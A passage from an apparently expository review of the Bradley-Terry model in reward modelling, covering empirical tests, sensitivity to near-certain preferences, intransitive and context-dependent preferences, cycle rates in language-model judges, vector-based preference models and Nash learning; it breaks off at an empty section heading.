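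Tang and colleagues tested the Bradley-Terry model on eight datasets, seven from games and one from Chatbot Arena. They fitted scores to a random half of the records and added them as two extra predictors to a Bradley-Terry model of the other half. If the model holds, the extra predictors should improve the fit no more than they would by chance. This test did not reject the model for Chatbot Arena or the card game Hearthstone, so the researchers used other predictors there, designed to capture cycles. With that change, they rejected the model on all eight datasets, with p-values of 0.001 or less. A further test, based on each player's past ratings, also rejected it on all eight at one of two step sizes.

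Rejecting the model doesn't imply that cycles are common, because players who improve or decline over time also violate its assumption of fixed scores. In seven of the eight datasets, strong players tended to meet strong opponents, so the equal sampling that the Borda result requires didn't hold.

The table shows the average loss when Elo and two systems that are more flexible predict the next result. One of the flexible systems gives each player a vector of numbers and can represent cycles, and the other uses each pair's past record.

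| Dataset | Comparisons per player | Elo | Vector ratings | Record of each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.571 | 0.583 | 0.675 |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.624 | 0.637 | 0.682 |
| Hearthstone | 4,626 | 0.690 | 0.685 | 0.685 |
| Chatbot Arena | 23,157 | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.662 |

Elo had a lower loss than the vector ratings on five of the eight datasets. On seven of them, the best system was Elo or one of two similar systems that also rank players by a single number. Tang and colleagues explain this by splitting the loss into the error of the best possible fit and the regret, which is the extra loss incurred while learning the parameters. A more flexible system can have a better best fit, but it needs more data to reduce its regret. In their experiments, the vector system's regret was typically too large for it to compete below about 1,000 games per player. With enough data, it did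 better on several datasets that violate the Bradley-Terry model. Chatbot Arena had plenty of data, but the vector system had no advantage there because its best possible fit was hardly better than Elo's.

Preference datasets for reward models are usually far sparser, which favours simple models. But the threshold of 1,000 games doesn't apply directly, because a reward model also learns from similar texts.

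### Near-certain preferences

A small error on a compared pair can cause a large error on a pair that nobody compared. If A beats B with probability 0.99 and B beats C with probability 0.01, multiplying the odds gives 99 × 1/99 = 1, so the model predicts 0.50 for A over C. Raising the probability that B beats C by one percentage point, to 0.02, changes the product to 99 × 1/49 = 2.02 and raises the prediction by 17 points, to 0.67.

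Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, derive the rate of this change. Write p₁₂, p₂₃ and p₁₃ for the probabilities of A over B, B over C and A over C. With p₁₂ held fixed, their formula is equivalent to

∂p₁₃/∂p₂₃ = p₁₃(1 − p₁₃) / [p₂₃(1 − p₂₃)].

At p₂₃ = 0.01 and p₁₃ = 0.50 the rate is 0.25/0.0099, or about 25. The rate is high when a known preference is nearly certain but the implied one is not. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that the rate has no upper limit in the Bradley-Terry model or in any smooth additive model, including Thurstone's.

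The projection theorem explains why training doesn't prevent such errors. If B beats C with probability 0.02 and the model predicts 0.01, the divergence is only 0.004 per comparison. If A then beats C with probability 0.67 and the model predicts 0.50, the divergence is 0.058, about 15 times as large. But the loss includes the second error only if the data contain comparisons of A with C.

This matters more often when near-certain preferences are common. If the two known probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the rate would exceed 2 in about 7% of cases and 10 in about 0.3%, by Xu and Kankanhalli's formula for the affected area. Both percentages would be higher in a dataset where most judgements are nearly unanimous.

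Xu and Kankanhalli tested for the effect by training the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct with direct preference optimization on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. In each dataset, the first animal beat the second in 99% of their comparisons, and no record compared the first with the third. The share of comparisons in which the second beat the third varied across datasets from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. The trained model's preferences shifted from near 0 to near 1 after comparatively small changes in the data, but some of the large shifts occurred where the formula doesn't predict them. The experiment therefore supports the general pattern more than the exact formula. Xu and Kankanhalli suggest that existing biases in the language model and difficulties in optimization may explain the mismatch.

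They describe a trade-off for developers, who can either model near-certain preferences accurately and accept this sensitivity, or weaken those preferences to make other predictions more stable. They also show that the Plackett-Luce model is less sensitive when it is trained on rankings of three or more responses, though such rankings cost more to collect.

### Strengths used as outcome probabilities

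*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a case in which the size of the strengths matters as well as their order. A language world model takes a description of a situation and an action and assigns a probability to each possible outcome. In the paper's simulation, a robot arm pushes a cube past an object that should not be touched. The 12 possible outcomes differ in where the cube ends up, whether anything hits the object and whether the cube drops. The researchers ran 80 variants of each push, varying friction, delay and position error, so they knew the true frequency of every outcome.

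They first trained a small language model on these frequencies until its estimates of the probability of a hazard were off by only 2.4 percentage points on new layouts. They then trained it further on comparisons. For each comparison, the simulation produced an actual outcome, and a judge picked whichever of two candidate outcomes was closer to it. The Bradley-Terry loss used the model's outcome probabilities as the strengths.

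The minimum of this loss puts an average of 37.9 percentage points of probability on outcomes that none of the 80 variants produces. Shi and colleagues computed this minimum before training, and the trained models put between 33 and 43 points on such outcomes, up from 0.8 before training. More comparisons didn't reduce the misplaced probability, which was 33 points with 16 comparisons per situation and between 38 and 43 with 64 or more.

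In a simpler example, a cube ends up on the left or the right with equal probability, and never in the middle. When the judge compares "middle" with "left", "middle" is closer whenever the cube went right, so each wins half the time. The same is true of the other two pairs. The strengths reflect how often each outcome wins comparisons rather than how often it happens, so all three are equal and the model gives the middle a probability of 1/3. The Bradley-Terry model fits these comparisons exactly, so this error can occur even when the cycle condition holds.

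Shi and colleagues also trained on the same comparisons with a loss that accounts for the judge's rule. This loss adds up the model's probabilities for all outcomes that would have led to the judge's verdict, and the true distribution minimizes it. With 64 comparisons per situation, the misplaced probability stayed below 1 point. The comparisons therefore contained enough information to preserve the true frequencies, but using this loss requires knowing exactly how the judge decides, and developers rarely know that about human annotators.

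Sampling also affected the order of the strengths in the study. Most candidates came from the model's own predictions, so likely outcomes appeared in more comparisons than unlikely ones. In 107 of the 153 situations where a hazard was possible but not certain, the order of the strengths at the minimum differed from the Borda order. Ties, which the loss omits, complicate the comparison. Without ties, a Bradley-Terry distribution would keep the Borda order under any sampling, so the differences suggest that these preferences also violate the cycle condition. The total misplaced probability at the minimum hardly depended on sampling, staying between 37.8 and 39.1 points for all five ways of drawing candidates, including uniform draws.

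The evidence comes from one simulated task with one language model and one judging rule. The 37.9-point figure also depends on which outcomes count as never happening. About half of the misplaced probability in the trained models was on physically impossible outcomes, such as a cube that drops off the table but ends up on it. The rest was on outcomes that are possible in principle, and some of these might occur under conditions the 80 variants didn't cover. When Shi and colleagues ran 252 variants per push instead of 80, the misplaced probability at the minimum fell from 37.9 to 34.4 points.

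## Intransitive preferences

Preferences are cyclic when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each more than half the time. Such preferences violate the cycle condition, so no Bradley-Terry scores reproduce them. A cycle can come from a single judge who follows a sensible rule, or from a group of judges who each have a consistent ranking. In both cases the Bradley-Terry fit averages over the cycle and doesn't reveal it, so one has to check the preferences themselves for cycles.

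### One judge with several criteria

Suppose a judge ranks three responses on accuracy, brevity and tone, with 1 as the best rank.

| Response | Accuracy | Brevity | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose response A is better than B on accuracy and brevity, B is better than C on accuracy and tone, and C is better than A on brevity and tone. A judge who chooses the response that is better on most criteria always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If the judge instead picks one criterion at random for each comparison, each of these preferences has probability 2/3, so they are still cyclic.

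The cycle arises because the judge counts the criteria on which each response is better and ignores how much better it is on each. If the judge instead gave each response points for accuracy, brevity and tone and compared the totals, no cycle could occur, because each response would have a single score.

### One judge who ignores small differences

Cycles can also occur when an annotator ignores small differences. Suppose answer A has no errors and 300 words, B has one error and 200 words, and C has two errors and 100 words. The annotator ignores a difference of one error and chooses the shorter answer, but considers a difference of two errors serious. They prefer B to A and C to B because the preferred answer is shorter, but prefer A to C because A is more accurate.

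The psychologist Amos Tversky tested this kind of rule in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), using five gambles in which a higher chance of winning came with a lower prize.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

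Each card showed a gamble's chance of winning as a shaded sector of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. Tversky expected people to choose the larger prize when two gambles were neighbours, and the better chance of winning when they were far apart. Someone who does this prefers a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e, but prefers e to a.

Tversky ran a preliminary session with 18 students and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. The eight then chose from each pair 20 times over several sessions. Most of them tended to choose as he had predicted, and their majority choices violated weak stochastic transitivity. Because he had selected them for the pattern, the experiment provides little evidence about how common it is.

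### Transitive judges pooled together

The Marquis de Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century that a group can have cyclic preferences even if none of its members do. Suppose a third of the judges rank three responses A > B > C, a third rank them B > C > A, and a third rank them C > A > B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

There is a limit to how strong such a cycle can be. Consider the three statements "A is better than B", "B is better than C" and "C is better than A". A judge with a strict ranking agrees with at least one of them and at most two, because agreeing with all three or with none would be a cycle. Averaging over judges gives

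1 ≤ p(A ≻ B) + p(B ≻ C) + p(C ≻ A) ≤ 2.

The upper bound is called the triangle inequality, and the lower bound is the same inequality for the loop in the opposite direction. Three probabilities of 0.6 sum to 1.8, so a group of transitive judges can produce them. For example, 80% of the judges could be split equally among the three rankings in Condorcet's example, and the other 20% equally among the three reversed rankings. The share who prefer A to B is then 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6, and the calculation is the same for the other two pairs.

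Three probabilities of 0.7 sum to 2.1, which no mixture of transitive judges can reach. A judge with cyclic preferences can agree with all three statements, so at least 10% of the judges must have such preferences. Occasional accidental errors don't change this conclusion. If every judge makes them equally often on every pair, all three probabilities move towards 1/2, and the sum for transitive judges stays between 1 and 2.

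A group can break the triangle inequality without having a majority cycle. In an earlier example, A beats B with probability 0.99, B beats C with 0.99 and A beats C with 0.51. The majority ranking is A, B, C, but the sum is 0.99 + 0.99 + 0.49 = 2.47, so at least 47% of the judges must have cyclic preferences. Strong stochastic transitivity guarantees the triangle inequality.

All of this assumes that the same mix of judges compares every pair. If one group compares A with B and a different group compares B with C, the sum can take any value up to 3 even though every judge is transitive.

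The argument also applies to one person whose ranking changes from one moment to the next. Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober used it in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) to reconsider Tversky's conclusion. They pointed out that a person who holds different transitive rankings on different occasions can violate weak stochastic transitivity without ever having cyclic preferences. With up to five options, a mixture of rankings can produce a set of choice probabilities exactly when every triangle inequality holds. They tested this condition on Tversky's data and on data from more than 20 other studies, and found that many of the datasets were consistent with transitive preferences. This weakens the evidence that individuals have cyclic preferences, but the Bradley-Terry model still cannot fit a majority cycle, whatever causes the cycle.

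### Cycles as the number of responses grows

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, calculate how likely majority cycles are in a panel of labelers. They assume that each labeler has a strict ranking of all n responses to a prompt, that labelers choose their rankings independently, and that all n! rankings are equally likely. Social choice theorists call the last assumption impartial culture. For three or more labelers, the probability of at least one cycle is then at least

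1 − c₁ e^(−c₂ n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that the theorem does not specify. The probability approaches 1 as responses are added, but the bound doesn't say how many responses it takes.

For three responses, cycles are fairly rare under these assumptions. With three labelers there are 6³ = 216 equally likely combinations of rankings, and 12 of them produce a cycle, which is 5.6%. With a very large panel, the probability is

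2 × [1/8 − 3 arcsin(1/3) / (4π)] = 0.088.

Liu and colleagues quote a 1973 formula for the probability that a large panel's majority preferences contain a cycle, 1 − n!/2^(n(n−1)/2), where n is the number of responses. For three responses, it gives 25%. The formula assumes that the majority's preferences on different pairs are independent, but they aren't, regardless of the number of labelers, because a labeler who ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C. In a simulation that drew the shares of the six rankings at random instead of assuming them equal, Liu and colleagues found cycles in about 6% of cases.

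Liu and colleagues conclude that, with high probability, reward models cannot accurately capture human preferences. This conclusion is much stronger than their evidence supports, because they assume impartial culture, under which all rankings are equally likely. A randomly chosen labeler then prefers y to y′ with probability 1/2 for every pair, and equal Bradley-Terry scores reproduce these probabilities exactly. The cycles come from drawing a finite panel. With 10,000 labelers, the share who prefer one response to another typically differs from 1/2 by about 0.005, so a cycle in the majority preferences hardly affects the fit. The result matters more if the panel itself is the group that a developer wants to represent, such as a committee of three.

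Even slight agreement among labelers removes the cycles in large panels. If a tenth of all labelers share one ranking and the rest choose at random, a labeler will prefer the higher-ranked item in any pair with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. A sufficiently large panel will then almost certainly reproduce the shared ranking.

When there are many responses, a panel's preferences can also contain a cycle and still be mostly consistent. Ten responses form 120 triples. If each triple has an 8.8% chance of being cyclic, a large panel would have about 10 cyclic triples on average, and the other 110 would be consistent.

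The theorem also requires less of a reward model than the Bradley-Terry model does. Liu and colleagues say a reward model captures preferences if it gives the majority's choice the higher score in every pair, and they prove that such a model exists exactly when there are no majority cycles. Preferences without majority cycles can still violate the Bradley-Terry model, as the earlier examples of consistent rankings showed.

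### Cycle rates in language-model judges

Cycles can rarely be counted in human preference datasets for reward models, because each response typically appears in only one comparison. Measured rates of cycles come mainly from language models acting as judges, which can easily compare every pair of responses.

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) had two OpenAI models compare answers to the instructions in AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended tasks. The answers came from four sets of three models, ranging from clearly different to nearly equal in ability, and the judges saw each pair in both orders. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested judges on long answers to questions, and *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tested Llama 3 models on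 responses from public preference datasets.

| Judge | Non-transitive triples | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, on coherence | 0.8% | Gupta and Kumar |
| Mistral-Small, on coherence | 4.1% | Gupta and Kumar |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0–8.5% | Xu and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | *LFQA-HP-1M* |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 10.8% | *Pairwise or Pointwise?* |
| Llama-4 | 12.2% | *LFQA-HP-1M* |
| Gemini-2.5 | 15.3% | *LFQA-HP-1M* |
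| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9–22.9% | Xu and colleagues |
| Coin flips | 25% | |

The rate for coin flips is 25% because two of the eight possible sets of verdicts on three pairs are cycles. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate is close to this. For GPT-4-Turbo, the rate was highest when the three models being compared were nearly equal in ability. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), summarising earlier work, reports that cycles are common and more frequent for weaker judges. The rates in the table come from different tasks and counting rules, so small differences between rows mean little. None of these judges is among the strongest models of late 2026.

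Even when few triples are cyclic overall, a judge can be seriously inconsistent on particular prompts. In Gupta and Kumar's test, between 33% and 50% of documents had at least one cycle on coherence, depending on the judge, and on fluency the share reached 67% for one judge. Each document had eight summaries, which form 56 triples, and on its worst document Mistral-Small had cycles in 17 of them. The maximum for eight items is 20, and coin flips would produce 14 on average, so its verdicts on that document were no more consistent than chance. Kendall and Smith proposed the number of cyclic triples as a measure of a judge's reliability.

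Some much higher figures come from a different measure. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a non-transitivity of 68% for the judge Qwen2.5-Max, which is the share of responses that belong to some cyclic group, where one can start from any response and return to it by following the judge's preferences. A single verdict can make that share very large. If a judge ranks 14 responses consistently, except that the last beats the first, all 14 belong to one cyclic group, but only 12 of the 364 triples are cyclic. The measure also counts a verdict as a tie if it changes with the order in which the responses are shown, and a mixture of ties and clear preferences can form a group without any strict cycle.

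Yu and colleagues then removed the verdicts responsible for these groups, about a fifth of the data, and trained judges on the rest. These judges were more consistent than judges trained on all the data, with 51% of responses in cyclic groups instead of 64%, but their agreement with human annotators was only 0.6 percentage points higher.

### Separating cycles from noise

A judge who follows the Bradley-Terry model will still produce cycles by chance. Suppose poems A, B and C have strengths 1, 2 and 4, and a judge compares each pair once. The verdicts form a cycle in one direction with probability 1/3 × 1/3 × 4/5 = 4/45, and in the other direction with the same probability, so about 18% of such triples are cyclic. If the judge instead prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 0.6, the rate is 0.6³ + 0.4³ = 28%. One verdict per pair is therefore not enough to tell whether a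 particular cycle reflects the judge's preferences or chance, and the overall rate of cycles is hard to interpret without knowing how close the responses are in strength.

Repeated comparisons distinguish the Bradley-Terry judge from the cyclic one. With 101 verdicts on each pair, the majority verdicts almost never form a cycle for the Bradley-Terry judge but do so about 94% of the time for the cyclic judge. This works only if the repeated verdicts vary independently. A language model that always picks its most probable answer returns nearly the same verdict every time, so any cycle is a stable property of the model under that prompt. The cycle may still depend on incidental features such as the order of the responses.

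Xu and colleagues found that the order in which the judge sees the responses explains some of the cycles they observed. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, order affected at least one of the three verdicts on over 96% of instructions. GPT-4-Turbo was much less sensitive to order. Averaging its preferences over both orders reduced its non-transitive cases by 17% to 44% compared with choosing an order at random, but it still produced some cycles on instructions where order never changed its verdict. Asking the judge to reason step by step made it less sensitive to order but increased the number of cycles.

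Gupta and Kumar interpret their cycles in two ways. They call the cycles sparse noise, because repairing the rankings by reversing as few verdicts as possible did not improve agreement with human rankings. They also write that the pattern is not random, because a few documents have most of the cycles. But noise can also concentrate cycles in a few documents. Some documents have summaries of nearly equal quality, which makes mistaken verdicts more likely, and one mistaken verdict can make several triples cyclic.

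*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) provides stronger evidence against noise as the explanation for intransitive choices. The researchers asked seven openly available models to compare 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city is larger and which isotope has the longer half-life. Each model judged every pair repeatedly, under four wordings and in both orders. The researchers compared the choices' departures from strong stochastic transitivity with those that chance would produce if each item had one score and independent noise. They rejected that explanation in nearly all cases. Violations remained significant for every model and task when they analysed each wording and order separately.

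In one cycle, the model GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman over the athlete. The test for strong transitivity rules out Bradley-Terry and Thurstone scores, but it does not measure how often cycles occur, because a violation need not be a cycle.

Chawla and colleagues propose that a single language model can behave like Condorcet's group of judges, using a different ranking each time it answers. They fitted a mixture of Bradley-Terry models, which draws one of several sets of scores for each choice and uses it to calculate the choice probabilities. The mixture often predicted held-out choices better than a single set of scores. The effective number of rankings ranged from 1.0 to 4.9 and was 2.6 for human answers to the car dilemmas. In 8 of the 29 combinations of judge and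 task, the fit used essentially one ranking, even though the earlier test had found violations for almost every model. A mixture of rankings may therefore explain some violations, but it doesn't explain all of them.

Cycles in individual verdicts can disappear when one averages over many prompts. Xu and colleagues compared 20 language models across all AlpacaEval instructions and found no cycle among their overall win rates. Smaller departures from transitivity remained. GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, so the two should have had the same win rate against Claude 3 Opus, but GPT-4-Turbo won 72% of the time and GPT-4o won 68%. Such departures can affect rankings in benchmarks that compare every model with one baseline, and only 20% of the models kept the same rank whichever baseline the researchers chose. The researchers therefore compared all pairs and fit a Bradley-Terry model, which cannot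 represent cycles but can still be a good way to average over them. With an adjustment for answer length, this raised the rank correlation with human votes in Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%.

### Vectors instead of scores

The simplest way to represent cycles is to train a network that takes both responses as input and returns the probability that the first is preferred. Such a network can learn any pattern of preferences, but it needs a separate evaluation for every pair. Comparing 100 responses this way takes 4,950 evaluations, while a Bradley-Terry reward model needs only 100. The network's prediction of which response is preferred can also depend on the order in which they are given.

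Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose a General Preference Model that avoids both problems. It evaluates each response once and returns a vector instead of a single score. In the two-dimensional case, response y gets the numbers a(y) and b(y), and the log-odds of y over y′ are

s(y, y′) = a(y) b(y′) − b(y) a(y′).

Swapping the responses reverses the formula's sign, so the two probabilities add up to 1. If b is 1 for every response, the formula reduces to a(y) − a(y′), which is the Bradley-Terry model.

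To represent a cycle, let each vector have length 1 and point at an angle θ. The log-odds of y over y′ are then sin(θ(y′) − θ(y)). If A, B and C point to 0, 120 and 240 degrees, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A are all sin 120° = 0.87, so each preference has a probability of 0.70. The full model sums several of these two-dimensional products, each with a weight that depends on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues prove that with enough dimensions it can represent any set of log-odds. This removes the cycle condition, so it can no longer be used to infer the result for a pair that nobody has compared.

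Zhang and colleagues tested whether the General Preference Model can learn cycles, using ratings of responses from the UltraFeedback dataset on four criteria, including honesty and helpfulness. They built each cycle by switching criteria between pairs, for example preferring A to B for its honesty and B to C for its helpfulness. The four resulting datasets had between 216 and 363 instances. The General Preference Model predicted 100% of the preferences correctly on all four, and a Bradley-Terry model predicted between 50% and 63%. On a cycle of three, no scores can put more than two of the three pairs in the right order, so the Bradley-Terry model could not have exceeded 67%. The test shows that the General Preference Model can represent cycles, but because the researchers created the cycles themselves, it doesn't show that judges' preferences contain enough of them to matter.

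They also trained both kinds of model on about 80,000 ordinary preference pairs and tested them on RewardBench, which checks whether a model picks the better of two responses. Accuracy rose from 74.9% to 82.3% with a small base model, Gemma-2B, and from 90.6% to 91.9% with the larger Llama-3.1-8B. These figures are for the best of four vector sizes. Each RewardBench item is a single pair with a fixed correct answer, so the benchmark contains no cycles to predict. The gain may come from other changes, such as the additional parameters or the way the model scales its output.

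Results are mixed for language models trained with the General Preference Model instead of the Bradley-Terry model. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with two methods and two sizes of preference model, and measured win rates on AlpacaEval after each of three rounds. With GPT-4-Turbo as the evaluator, the General Preference Model led to a higher win rate in all 12 comparisons, by 0.7 to 4.9 percentage points. It also led to longer responses, which language-model evaluators tend to favour. In the most extreme case, responses averaged 3,249 tokens, compared with 1,969 with the Bradley-Terry model. After a correction for length, the General Preference Model led to a lower win rate in 10 of the 12 comparisons.

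*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* extends this work by explicitly separating the transitive and cyclic parts of preferences. Tang and colleagues compared vector ratings with Elo, and their results suggest that vector ratings predict better only when cycles are both common and well sampled.

### Nash learning from human feedback

When no response beats all the others, as can happen with cyclic preferences, it is not obvious what a language model should learn to produce. Rémi Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed an answer in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). They treat the problem as a game between two policies, where a policy is a rule that gives each response a probability of being produced. Let P(π ≻ π′) be the probability that a judge prefers a response drawn from policy π to one drawn from policy π′. In its basic form, the method looks for the policy that does best against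 its strongest opponent:

max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′).

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player can gain by changing policy if the other does not. Because the two players have the same options, an equilibrium policy wins at least half the time on average against any other policy.

Suppose A beats B with probability 0.7, B beats C with 0.6 and C beats A with 0.6. The equilibrium policy produces A a quarter of the time, B a quarter of the time and C half of the time. Against an opponent who always produces A, it wins with probability

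0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5,

and the result is the same against B or C. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equally frequent comparisons would give A the highest score, because A has the highest average probability of winning. A language model trained to maximise that score without any restriction would always produce A, which loses to C 60% of the time.

Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the equilibrium consists of a single response exactly when one response beats every other more than half the time. Such a response can exist even if the others form a cycle, and the cycle then has no effect on the policy. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the response with the highest score beats all others, so Nash learning and unrestricted reward maximisation choose the same response.

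The two methods can also differ when preferences contain no cycle. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two of five labelers rank three responses A, B, C, and the other three rank them C, A, B. A majority prefers C to each of the others, so Nash learning always produces C. The Bradley-Terry fit ranks A first, because A always beats B and beats C 40% of the time. Two labelers rank C last, and none rank A last. Whether C is the better choice depends on how one thinks a group should decide, and a more accurate preference model would not answer that question.

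Liu and colleagues present Nash learning as a way to preserve minority preferences, since a policy that mixes responses gives some weight to each. But the equilibrium policy mixes responses only when no response wins a majority against every other. If 51% of judges prefer one response to every alternative, the policy always produces that response and gives no weight to those the other 49% prefer. They show that a response that beats all others becomes rare as the number of responses grows, but they again assume that all rankings are equally likely.

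Nash learning requires a preference model for pairs and training against a changing opponent, which takes more computation than maximising a fixed score. According to Liu and colleagues, the original algorithm needs one optimisation loop inside another. They propose a single-loop version and report that Llama-3.2-1B, trained with it, beat the untrained base model 60.55% of the time. Training with a Bradley-Terry reward model would probably also improve on the base model, so this comparison doesn't show that being able to represent cycles caused the gain.

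## Preferences that depend on the pair, the circumstances or the judge

The Bradley-Terry model requires a response to have the same score in every comparison. Judges' preferences can violate this requirement without forming a cycle. A small difference may decide between two similar responses but have almost no effect on the choice between two dissimilar ones. The presentation of the responses can also affect the choice, and judges may disagree about what makes a response good.

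### Similar options are easier to compare

In an example that goes back to Gérard Debreu and Amos Tversky, people choose between free trips. Suppose they choose Paris over Rome with probability 0.5, and Paris plus one dollar over Paris alone with probability 0.99. The Bradley-Terry model then implies that they choose Paris plus a dollar over Rome with probability 0.99. But a dollar hardly matters to someone choosing between two cities, so the true probability stays near 0.5.

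These preferences are not cyclic, but they violate strong stochastic transitivity, so no additive model fits them either. If people compare all three pairs equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit gives Paris plus a dollar a 0.81 probability of beating plain Paris and a 0.68 probability of beating Rome. It also gives Rome a 0.68 probability of beating plain Paris, although people like the two equally.

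The same problem can arise when a dataset contains edited responses. Suppose A has one typo, A′ is A with the typo corrected, and C is a better answer than either. Judges prefer A′ to A with probability 0.99 and C to A with probability 0.9. If the data contain only these two pairs, the scores fit them exactly and imply odds of 99/9, or 11 to 1, for A′ over C. But judges who compare A′ and C directly would still prefer C about nine times in ten, so the scores rank the two in the wrong order. If judges prefer A′ to A with probability 0.999 instead, the implied probability of A′ over C rises from 0.92 to 0.99. Xu and Kankanhalli describe this kind of sensitivity to near-certain preferences.

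One explanation is that the two Paris trips are easy to compare because they differ only in the dollar. In the earlier model with a noise scale b, suppose the dollar adds 0.05 to the score. Paris plus a dollar then beats Rome with probability 0.51 if b = 1 for that pair, and beats plain Paris with probability 0.99 if b = 0.011 for that pair.

If b can take any value for each pair, this model fits all preferences whose majority choices form a consistent ranking. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) examines what can still be tested when we know which comparisons are harder. For example, if A scores higher than B, B scores higher than C, and A and C are the easiest pair to compare, then the log-odds of A over C must be at least the sum of the log-odds of A over B and of B over C.

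Another explanation is that people compare two options only on the features that stand out. *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features* (Bower and Balzano, 2020) builds this into the Bradley-Terry model. An item's score is a weighted sum of its features, but in each comparison the judge uses only some of them, for example the t features on which the two items differ most.

With t = 2, their model can reproduce the preferences among the trips. Suppose Paris has 10 points for art and 6 for food, Rome has 6 for art and 10 for food, and both features have a weight of 1. The dollar counts as 1 point on a third feature, money, with a weight of 4.6. Art and food differ most between Paris plus a dollar and Rome, and their differences cancel out, so each trip is preferred with probability 0.5. Only money differs between the two Paris trips, so the one with the dollar is preferred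 with probability σ(4.6) = 0.99.

The two explanations give the same three preference probabilities but differ on how much the dollar is worth. If the comparison is merely easy, the dollar may be worth very little. Bower and Balzano assume that the true ranking uses all features, so in this example Paris plus a dollar really is 4.6 points better than Rome, and people overlook that advantage.

Bower and Balzano give a real case from a survey about the shapes of legislative districts. Respondents judged district A more compact than B in 100% of comparisons, B more compact than C in 67%, and A more compact than C in 70%. Strong stochastic transitivity would require 100% for A over C. Their model can represent such data and predict results for new items, but the modeler has to specify in advance which features people use for each pair.

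*Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice* (2020) lets the weight on each feature depend on the available options. In its restaurant example, diners care more about fast service when the available restaurants are cheap, and more about the wine selection when they are expensive. A restaurant's score then changes with its competitor, so the score differences no longer cancel around a loop of comparisons.

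### Choices from longer lists

Developers sometimes ask annotators to rank several responses together and then split each ranking into pairs. The other responses on the list can influence how annotators order a given pair. For example, a decoy, which is clearly worse than one response but not clearly worse than the others, can make that response look better.

Suppose judges like A, B and C equally when they compare them in pairs, but 65% rank A above B in a list that also includes a sloppier copy of A. If a dataset takes the pair A and B from such lists and the other two pairs from plain comparisons, A beats B with probability 0.65, while B and C tie, as do A and C. The Bradley-Terry model can't fit these probabilities, because if B and C tie, A must beat C as often as it beats B. If each pair came from lists with a suitable decoy, like the sloppier copy of A, then A could beat B, B could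 beat C and C could beat A, each with probability 0.65.

In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) study judges who pick only their favourite from a set. Developers usually fit such choices with a model that assumes Luce's axiom, under which adding an option never changes the odds between two others. The axiom fails when some options are near-duplicates. Suppose 60% of judges like responses 1 and 2 equally and dislike response 3, while the other 40% like only response 3. In a direct comparison, response 1 beats response 3 with probability 0.6. When judges choose from all three, the 60% split evenly between responses 1 and 2, so each wins 30% of the time and response 3 wins 40%. The fitted model therefore gives response 3 the highest score, by log(4/3) = 0.29.

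Splitting these choices into pairs doesn't solve the problem. If each choice counts as a win over both other responses, response 3 wins 40 of every 70 records that compare it with response 1. The Bradley-Terry model fits these records exactly and still ranks response 3, the minority's favourite, first. Full rankings avoid this, because 60% of judges rank response 1 above response 3 whether or not response 2 is on the list.

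Xu and colleagues also calculate when the order reverses. Suppose a language model generates each set of n responses and writes the kind that the majority likes with probability ζ. With enough data, the fit favours the minority's kind if the majority's share of the judges is below

(ζ − ζⁿ) / (1 − ζⁿ − (1 − ζ)ⁿ).

For pairs, this threshold is 1/2 whatever ζ is, so the majority's kind always gets the higher score. For sets of four, the threshold rises with ζ. At ζ = 0.8 it is 0.66, so a 60% majority is too small and the minority's kind scores higher. This reversal is therefore more likely when the language model already writes mostly what the majority likes.

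Xu and colleagues tested this on the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, using concise answers from GPT-3.5 and more informative ones from GPT-4. A simulated judge chose GPT-4's answers about 70% of the time. A reward model trained on 800 pairs predicted the judge's choice in about 70% of test pairs, but when trained on 800 sets of one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, it was correct in fewer than half. The experiment used one prompt and no human judges, and Xu and colleagues say the flaw is "not pronounced" in the usual training on pairs.

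### Position and ties

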